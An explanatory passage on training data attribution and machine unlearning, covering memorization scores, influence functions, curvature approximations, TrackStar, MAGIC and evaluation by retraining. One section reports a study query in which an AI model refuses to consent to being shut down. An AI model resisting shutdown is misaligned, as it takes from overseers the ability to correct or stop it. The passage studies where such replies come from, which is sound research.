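# Identifying and Removing Specific Training Data from a Trained AI Model

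## How training data shapes a model, and why it cannot simply be deleted

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples led a machine-learning model to a given output or ability. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model. Both fields have grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and often learn only later that some of the text was private, copyrighted, wrong or dangerous.

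Several groups want training data removed from models, for different reasons. Since 2018, individuals have been able to invoke the right to erasure of personal data in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Machine-learning researchers often read that right as covering trained models as well as stored files, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as still up for debate. Authors, artists and publishers object to models that reproduce their work. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. Developers worry about misuse, for instance when the training set includes a paper on designing viruses. Other reasons for removal, listed in the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), are biased reasoning, toxic answers and backdoors, which are hidden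 triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that software should be able to forget a piece of data and everything computed from it. One of their motives was privacy. Another was security, since an attacker can make a malware detector miss malware by slipping false samples into its training set. The third was everyday annoyance. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the laptop's owner kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search record. Researchers had worked on the same problem more than a decade earlier for one kind of classifier, the support vector machine, under the name "decremental learning".

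### What training does to the weights

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the formula takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are worthless. The training text supplies the right answers because it shows which token came next.

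The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each entry stating how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A training step then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

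new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the length of the step. (The optimizers in common use also rescale the gradient for each weight, which does not change the basic picture.)

A single document contributes very little to a model's training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a model with 6.9 billion weights that was pretrained on 500 billion tokens. The batches held about 4.2 million tokens each, which makes roughly 119,000 steps, and the learning rate peaked at 0.0003. A 1,000-token news article that occurs once in such a data set is used in a single step, where it makes up about one four-thousandth of the batch. The training software averages the gradient over the whole batch before it changes any weights, so the article's contribution is mixed with that of thousands of other texts and becomes a tiny change spread across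 billions of weights. Because a vast number of other documents also shape each weight, no weight holds the article's contribution alone.

Pretraining is this first, long phase on general text. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a much smaller and more selective set, such as examples of good answers to questions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. It reports 45 billion tokens for the family's post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning.

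The effect of a document also changes after the training step in which it appears, so its timing matters as well as its content. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 100,000 steps and tracked three individual batches. The probability that the model assigned to a batch jumped immediately after the step on that batch, then much of the gain faded as training continued on other text. In the same run, they marked some of the training data with faint random noise, and the marks from late in training were easier to detect at the end than the early ones.

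Recording the change that a document caused and subtracting it later does not remove all of its influence, because training is incremental, as *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains. The software computes each gradient at the current weights, which depend on every earlier step. If a document entered at step 40,000 of the 119,000, it affected the starting weights for each of the remaining 79,000 steps, and each step would have come out slightly differently without it. Subtracting the original change leaves those later effects in place. Training programs also shuffle the data randomly and run on parallel hardware whose timing varies, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and comparing weights does not reveal which data went in.

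### Deleting a row and retraining a model

Each record in a database has its own place, so an administrator can find it, delete it without changing the others, and check that it is gone. Bogen and colleagues point out that a training set can be handled this way before training begins, but a trained model cannot.

Deleting data from some simple models is almost as easy as deleting it from a database. For example, a spam filter may work from counts, such as how many spam messages contain the word "prize". To forget one message, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the filter. Cao and Yang generalised this idea by rewriting a range of learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums. On Zozzle, a malware detector, forgetting one sample took less than a second by this method and more than a day by retraining. The method works because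 each sample's term in the sum can be computed without reference to what the model has already learned from the others. In a deep neural network, each sample's effect depends on what the model has already learned, and Bourtoule and colleagues note that no efficient way exists to put its training into this form.

The remaining option is to train again without the data, which is also how the field defines success. The forget set is the set of training examples whose effect is to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. If D is the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, then the original model is A(D) and the retrained model is A(D without S). Because training is random, A(D without S) is strictly a distribution of possible models, and a removal method should produce a model that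 could plausibly have come from that distribution.

Retraining is simple but expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that making its 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at market prices. The 6.9-billion-weight model described above cost about $35,000, so researchers can afford to retrain it to check other methods. The difficulty with a large commercial model is that thousands of people may ask for erasure at different times, so the company has to retrain it repeatedly, even if it handles the requests in batches.

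Retraining a model without certain examples removes only what the model learned from those examples alone, and sometimes that is nothing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a data set of simple shapes, from which someone wants to remove two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still gets the two circles right because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rare. Making a model ignorant of circles is a different aim from removing the influence of particular circles, although researchers commonly call both "unlearning".

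### Influence and the memorization score

What a model owes to an example is called the example's influence. It is a counterfactual quantity, a comparison between the model trained with the example and the model that the same procedure would have produced without it. The simplest case is an example's influence on itself. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this a formal definition for classifiers, models that assign a label y to an input x:

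mem(i) = Pr[model trained on D gives xᵢ the label yᵢ] − Pr[model trained on D without example i gives xᵢ the label yᵢ]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabeled "chair". A researcher trains 100 models on the full data, and 95 of them output "chair" for this photograph. Of 100 models trained without the photograph, 2 do. The memorization score is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so the label almost certainly came from the example itself. For a typical cat photograph with the right label, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.97, giving a score of 0.01. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

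The extension to other examples changes only the input on which one tests the models:

infl(i → j) = Pr[model trained on D gets example j right] − Pr[model trained on D without example i gets example j right]

If the training data contain a single photograph of a hairless cat, its influence can be measured on a new photograph of another hairless cat. If models trained with the first photograph get the new one right 70% of the time, and models trained without it do so 40% of the time, the influence is 0.30. This is often called cross-influence, and it can be negative when an example makes the model worse at something else.

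Measuring these quantities directly takes an absurd amount of computing. For a data set of 50,000 examples, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that leaving out one example at a time would require millions of training runs. They trained 2,000 models instead, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For any example they could then compare the models that happened to include it with those that did not, so the same 2,000 models served for every example at once. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or higher. Leaving all of these out lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so the memorized images were worth more than average. The two researchers also found 1,298 test images that depended strongly on exactly one training image. (Influence functions,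 which estimate the same difference from gradients and curvature, avoid the retraining.)

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the definition to text by measuring how many tokens of a document a model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65. A formulaic report on stock options, which had many near-copies in the collection, scored 0.04. Most documents outside the training set were barely influenced by any single training document. The exceptions were mainly texts with a near-copy in the training data, such as two websites' versions of the same agency report. The models were tiny by current standards and trained on their data 60 times over, far more than is usual for large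 models, so the exact scores will not carry over to large models.

### Why common facts survive and rare strings may not

Thousands of web pages state or imply that Paris is in France. If one of them is removed, the gradients from the others still push the weights the same way, so the retrained model can state the fact as reliably as before. If a private telephone number appears on only one page and the model can produce it, that ability came from that page, and retraining without the page should remove it. Often, though, the model never absorbed the number in the first place. Zhang and colleagues found that even after 60 passes, 85% of the news documents they studied had never scored above 0.2.

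Feldman's theory explains why training a model to learn common facts and ignore one-off details makes it less accurate. Natural data have a long tail, meaning that rare types of example together make up a large share of the whole. When an odd example appears only once, a training procedure cannot distinguish a fluke from the only example so far of a type that will appear again. In a simplified mathematical model with 50,000 types and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only ones of their type, and a procedure that does not fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. The argument concerns classifiers, but it suggests that good performance involves some memorization.

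Near-duplicates complicate the division into common and rare data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some records were unique, and others had four near-copies with one token changed. The average influence of a record on itself, measured as the reduction in loss, was 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-copies. Yet when prompted with the questions, the models produced answers far closer to the true ones for the records with near-copies (0.36 against 0.07 on a standard measure of overlap). A low influence score for one copy therefore doesn't show that the model won't reproduce the text. Each copy scores low because the model can learn nearly the same text from the others, so anyone who wants to remove the text has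 to find all of them.

### Membership, attribution and removal

Whether a document was in the training data, whether it caused a certain output, and whether its effect can be removed are separate questions, and evidence about one often does little to answer the others.

Anyone who has the training data can search it to check whether a text was included. An outsider without the data has to rely on membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Meeus and colleagues note that such tests have had limited success on the pretraining data of language models. Even a search needs a rule for when two texts count as the same, and the result depends heavily on that rule. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete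 word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages. The original data contained near-duplicates of all the remaining passages that they looked up. When they deleted anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained model could still complete about 1%. The passages left after stricter deletion were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

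They also produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning a small model on many copies of a recent text, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. The model then completed the original word for word. Bordt and Pawelczyk obtained a similar result during pretraining. Their model completed 74.4% of the test passages, although none had appeared verbatim in its data. A word-for-word completion is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on something very like the text, but weaker evidence that it trained on one particular file.

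Attribution requires showing that a document affected the model's output, not just that it was in the training data. The stock-options report was in the training data but made almost no difference to anything, including the model's ability to predict the report itself. Proof of membership is enough for a publisher who wants to show that a model trained on a book, but claiming a share of the revenue from a particular answer requires attribution. In many cases, no single document will have mattered much to the answer.

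Removal does not always require attribution. If a person names the files to be erased, the company can retrain without them and never learn how they affected the model. Attribution becomes necessary when the request names a behaviour. For example, a developer who wants to remove a model's ability to help make a toxic molecule must first work out which documents taught it that ability. There may be no clear set of documents to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains. The new model might still draw a recognisable Spiderman from what it learned from the remaining data.

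## Influence functions: estimating an example's effect without retraining

Measuring influence by retraining takes a lot of computation even at small scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of retraining to check its attributions. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate how the weights would shift if one training example counted slightly less, and how that shift would change the loss on a query (any input and output someone wants to explain).

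Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s as part of robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Jaeckel described one version in 1972 and Hampel another in 1974, and Cook applied the idea to linear regression in 1977. Early data sets were tiny, and one study from 1980 had 24 points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning.

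### The derivation

Suppose there are n training examples. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the weights are θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n examples. Training finds the weights θ̂ that make R as small as possible. Now change the weight of one example z by a small amount ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

If ε is slightly negative, z counts slightly less. If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting z.

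At the lowest point of a smooth surface, the gradient (written ∇) is zero. If the minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, then

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, each gradient roughly equals its old value plus its rate of change times Δ. The rate of change of a gradient is the curvature of the surface. With many weights, the curvature is a square table of second derivatives called the Hessian. Let H be the Hessian of R, and H_z the Hessian of the loss on z alone:

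∇R(θ̂) + H Δ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + ε H_z Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so the derivation drops it. Solving for Δ and setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated shift in the weights when z is gone:

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

To carry the shift over to a query q, one multiplies it by the query's own gradient, entry by entry, and adds up the results (the raised T stands for this operation):

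change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means that the loss on the query would rise without z, so z was helping.

The gradient of z measures the strength and direction of that example's pull on the weights. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel, so deleting one makes the weights move. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training examples, determines how far. The weights move a long way in flat directions but only a little in steep ones, where even a small movement raises the loss on many of the other examples. The query's gradient then determines whether movement in a given direction affects the query.

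Koh and Liang tried the formula on a simple model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They first removed most of the children from its 20,000 training records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these errors, by the formula's estimate, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Looking at the model's weights would not have revealed the cause, because 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

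### A worked example

Fitting a mean is a very small training problem. The model has a single weight m, and its loss on a number x is ½(m − x)². For the data 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the average loss is lowest at m = 10.

The gradient for the 30 is 10 − 30 = −20. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so H and its inverse are both 1. The estimated shift from removing the 30 is (1/5) × 1 × (−20) = −4, which gives an estimated new mean of 6. The true mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5.

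The gap comes from the term that the derivation dropped. H includes the resistance of all five numbers, among them the 30 itself, but after the removal only four are left to resist. The curvature falls from 1 to 4/5. Keeping the dropped term gives (1 − 1/5)Δ = −4, so Δ is −5 and the answer is exactly right. (Some methods of guaranteed removal take this more accurate step, known as a Newton step.)

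For a mean, the estimated shift is (n − 1)/n times the true shift, a negligible error with a million numbers. But in a model with many weights, the error can be large even when the data set is large. If z is the only example that depends on some direction in the weights, it contributes nearly all the curvature in that direction, and the formula can badly underestimate the effect of removing it. This is most likely to happen with one-off examples, which models are also most likely to memorize.

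Estimating the change in the query's loss from the change in the weights adds a separate error. Suppose the query is the number 12. Its loss at m = 10 is 2 and its gradient is −2, so the formula predicts a rise of (−2) × (−4) = 8. At the true new mean of 5, the loss is 24.5, a rise of 22.5. The formula approximates the curved loss with a straight line, so it is accurate only for small shifts.

### How neural networks break the assumptions

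The derivation assumes that the problem is convex, meaning the loss surface is a bowl with one lowest point, and that training reached that point. It also assumes that H has an inverse, which requires the surface to curve upward in every direction. Fitting a mean meets these conditions, as does logistic regression (a simple classifier) with a standard penalty on large weights.

A neural network's loss surface has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. The formula describes only how a nearby minimum shifts, but a network retrained from scratch may reach a different minimum for reasons unrelated to the deleted example.

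Developers also tend to stop training before reaching a minimum, either to save money or because training for too long makes a model worse on new data. The derivation assumes that the gradient of R is zero, but in these models it is not. If someone deletes an example from the training data and resumes training such a model, much of the resulting change comes from the extra training.

Finally, large networks have more weights than the data can determine. For example, if a model outputs the product of its two weights and the right answer is 6, the weights 2 and 3 fit perfectly, as do 1 and 6 and every pair on the curve between them. The loss has no curvature along that curve, so inverting H amounts to dividing by zero. Away from a minimum, some curvatures can be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the original formula is undefined under these conditions.

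Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights. This rules out negative curvature for the usual losses. They also use damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction to avoid dividing by zero. H⁻¹ then becomes (G + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that the results depend on λ and that there is no obvious way to choose it. The survey also covers a criticism that matters for memorized text. An example the model predicts confidently has a gradient close to zero, so it tends to rank as uninfluential, even if the model is confident only because it was trained on that example.

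Koh and Liang tested a damped version on a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had 2,616 weights and had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by deleting an image and continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch.

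### What the formula estimates in practice

Later tests on neural networks often found that influence estimates matched retraining poorly. Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), and split the mismatch into five parts. Two are ordinary errors, from the straight-line approximation and from the rough numerical method used in place of the exact inverse. The other three arise because the formula starts from the trained weights instead of random ones, because damping holds the weights near their trained values, and because training had not finished. These three made up most of the mismatch in every neural network they tested, including a small language model.

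Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They named the quantity it estimates the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of weights that minimises

(average change in predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the current weights)

A Bregman divergence, which is built from the loss function, measures the change in predictions and is zero when they stay the same. So the PBRF starts from the finished model and makes it worse at z, while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were.

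They then deleted random training images of handwritten digits and compared the formula's estimates of the change in test loss with three measured changes. The table gives the correlations for five types of network, from a plain multilayer network to the deeper ResNet-20.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the existing weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
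| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures for retraining look worse than they are because deleting one image out of thousands changes a network very little, and Deng and colleagues note that the randomness of training can hide such a small effect. Influence estimates still match the PBRF strikingly well, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as the way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

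Data removal is judged against a model retrained without the deleted examples. For a neural network, an influence score instead estimates how the finished model would respond to a small local change. That is often enough to find mislabelled examples or to list documents that may be responsible for a behaviour, but a high score does not prove that the behaviour would disappear if the developer retrained without the document. Bae and colleagues also found that the linear approximation gets much worse as the number of deleted examples grows, and a forget set may contain thousands.

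### Approximating the curvature of a large model

Even the repaired formula can't be computed directly for very large models, because the Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by computing its effect on one gradient at a time. They started from the query's gradient and corrected it repeatedly, and each correction took about as much computation as a gradient. The result can be reused for every training example, but each new query needs its own calculation, often with thousands of steps.

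The alternative that takes the least compute is plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction in the weights, so it ignores how the other training data limits changes to them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) found that, on a language model with 810 million weights, gradient similarity tracked the PBRF less well than methods that use curvature. The texts it ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the query.

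K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses a simplified version of the curvature matrix. It first assumes that different layers do not interact, which splits the huge matrix into one block per layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights to get its outputs, so the gradient for each weight is the product of one input value and the gradient at one output. K-FAC then assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. This reduces each block to two much smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients vary together. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the block.

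The two small matrices have far fewer entries than the full block. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block has 16 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) fixes part of the error from the independence assumption. K-FAC's matrices give a set of directions in the weights and an estimate of the curvature along each one. EK-FAC keeps the directions but remeasures the curvature along them from real gradients. This adds 4 million numbers for the layer above, for a total of 21 million, or 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. The method still ignores interactions between layers, and it misses any pattern within a layer that does not line up with K-FAC's directions.

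### Language models with up to 52 billion weights

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously analysed with influence functions had 300 million. The researchers covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights, and treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed. Leaving out the attention weights loses some accuracy. It lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 in a test on a very small language model in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025).

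Once the curvature was tractable, the training gradients took the most compute. Computing one for every text in the training set takes as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried shortlisting 10,000 texts that shared words with the query, but this misses texts with a related meaning and different wording. They also tried compressing the gradients of many queries so that they fit in memory together, then comparing each training gradient with all of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens this way, but this was only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some texts more influential than the ones they found.

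One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated. For the largest, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer named Hal does not want its crew to leave. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work, adds that the English texts influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the exchange much more strongly in larger models.

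Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training sequences, but not in just a handful. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries plotted for the largest model studied, no single sequence would have raised the probability of the reply by more than a factor of e (about 2.7), and few came close. Removing such a behaviour by deleting its sources would therefore require deleting a great many documents.

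Another finding was that a text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A sentence with the same content in the reverse order had almost no influence.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than against the results of retraining, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training. They analysed only pretrained models, but the shutdown reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores therefore concern how such a reply became possible rather than why the assistant gave it.

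### Random projection and TrackStar

If every training gradient were stored, each new query would need only a quick comparison with them. But a gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing millions of them is impractical. Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients and therefore the similarity scores. Deng and colleagues note that the shortened version leaves out any curvature outside the randomly chosen directions.

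TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made it possible to search an entire pretraining set in this way. For each text, the method

1. computes the gradient and divides each entry by its typical size, which the optimizer has already recorded during training;
2. shortens the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection;
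3. corrects for curvature, using a matrix that also reduces the weight of directions common to all the queries, such as those due to the fixed wording "is located in the following country";
4. scales the result to length 1.

The score is the product of the two processed gradients. Chang and colleagues applied this method to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of its training data. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

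To see which corrections mattered, they took the passages that each version of the method ranked highest, trained the finished model for one more step on each, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. With neither the curvature correction nor the scaling, the average rise was 0.04 percentage points. Scaling the gradients to length 1 raised it to 1.95, and the full method reached 2.11. Scaling helped most because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest.

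However, the scaling discards the size of each gradient, so the score can rank documents but no longer estimates how much the loss would change without one. It would be a poor basis for dividing up royalties, for example. The projection also discards information that could improve results for a large model. For the 8-billion-weight model, Chang and colleagues' results were still improving at 65,536 numbers per passage, the most that memory allowed.

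### Bayesian influence functions

A newer approach avoids inverting the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many slightly different versions of the trained model. Starting from the trained weights, their program takes small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards where they began. At each stop it records the loss on every training example and every query. The influence of example i on query j is then

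influence = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the losses on a document and a query tend to be low in the same versions of the model, then giving the document more weight would favour those versions and lower the loss on the query. Flat directions cause no division by zero, since the weights simply wander along them. The method also works for any type of layer, including attention.

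For simple models, the new method gives nearly the same result as the classical formula. In the mean example it again gives a shift of −4 and an estimate of 6, because it still measures the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. On an image classifier with about 2 million weights, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. On the largest language models they timed, it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC at comparing 400 training sequences with 18 queries. On a language model with 14 million weights, the only one on which they checked predictions against retraining, it was less accurate than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well from language models.

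The speed advantage holds only for small searches. Every sampled version of the model has to process every training text, and the timing test used 2,000 versions. Doing this for a whole pretraining set would take hundreds of times as much compute as training the model did. In a conference presentation of the same title, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the current limits at about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion weights. TrackStar searched 3,200 times as much text. Kreer, Wu and colleagues also list as unsolved how to choose the method's settings, such as the strength of the pull towards the original weights. These settings help define the quantity that the method measures.

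## How well attribution finds the data responsible

The most direct way to test an attribution method is to remove some of the training data, retrain the model, and compare the result with the method's prediction. This takes many training runs, so researchers have done it only on small models or on the fine-tuning stage of larger ones.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) turns this check into a single number. To compute it for one query, a researcher

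1. draws many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as 1% of the examples;
2. trains a model without each subset and records its loss on the query;
3. predicts each loss by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples;
4. calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

A rank correlation is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Researchers usually report the average over many queries.

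The LDS depends only on the order of a method's predictions, not their size. Suppose that leaving out each of four subsets raises the loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 respectively. A method that predicts rises of 1, 2, 3 and 50 gets a perfect score. The subsets are also random, so each one mixes helpful, harmful and irrelevant examples. A forget set rarely has this mix, and a method with a good LDS may still mispredict the effect of removing all the top-ranked documents.

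### MAGIC: differentiating through the training run

Most attribution methods do badly on this test with neural networks. Part of the error comes from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, because no attribution score can predict the differences it causes. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the seed, so that the final loss depends only on the training data, and estimates how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

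They attach to each training example an importance, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. An importance of 0 leaves the example out. MAGIC computes how fast the query's loss would change with each importance by working backwards through the run. The program

1. starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights;
2. reloads the last training step and calculates how much each example in that batch affected the query through that step;
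3. converts the gradient into one for the weights as they stood before the step;
4. repeats this back to the first step and adds up each example's contributions.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight m that starts at 0, a loss of ½(m − x)² and a learning rate of 0.5. A training step on 4 moves m to 2, and a step on 8 then moves it to 5. For the query 6, the gradient of the loss at m = 5 is −1. Raising the importance of the 8 would increase m at a rate of 3, so the query's loss would change at a rate of −3. The second step halves any earlier change in m, so the gradient before that step is −0.5. Raising the importance of the 4 would increase m at a rate of 2 in the first step, so the query's loss would change at a rate of −1. MAGIC therefore predicts that the query's loss would rise by 1 without the 4 and by 3 without the 8.

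The true rises are 1.5 and 7.5. MAGIC follows the real training run, so it does not need to assume that training reached a minimum. Like the influence formula, though, it uses a straight-line approximation, and the resulting error is large here because each example is half of the data.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on a small image classifier, where existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97 for the fine-tuning data, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, but they became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%.

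MAGIC must replay the training run for each query, which costs 3 to 5 times as much as the training did. At that rate, a single query about the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, which cost about $2.75 million to make, would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, in which a small change in an example's importance has a predictable effect, and many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround treats the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the data in those steps.

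Methods that need less compute approximate the same backward calculation, and they are sensitive to the details of training. Most assume plain gradient steps, although developers nearly always use an optimizer called AdamW, which averages and rescales gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and tests it on the fine-tuning of a Llama model with about 1 billion weights. The AdamW version improved the correlation between the scores and the true effect of dropping an example from one training step from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

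### MAGE and SPELL: sharing replays

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) introduced two algorithms that share replays among queries. In both, because differentiation is linear, a replay that starts from a weighted mixture of several queries' gradients returns the same mixture of their influence scores. The algorithms choose a limited number of mixtures, run one replay for each, and estimate every query's scores from the patterns found in the replays. Each replay also needs a forward pass through training to measure how strongly each query follows the pattern that replay found.

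MAGE chooses mixtures that recover the influence scores as accurately as possible, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL weights all queries equally to maximise the average LDS. Chen and colleagues tested both on an image classifier with 10 million weights and a language model with 92 million. For the language model, they attributed only the fine-tuning, which used 2,048 passages from simple stories. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

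| Method | Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the replays keeps about half of the accuracy. This is better than the alternatives tested with the same amount of compute, but much less accurate than MAGIC, and the models are tiny.

### Models trained with and without a property

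A high LDS shows that the scores predict losses, but not that the top-ranked documents contain what the model learned. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence* with pairs of small GPT-2-style language models. They trained one model in each pair on all the data and the other on the data without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The deleted sentences probably taught the first model the answers to these questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

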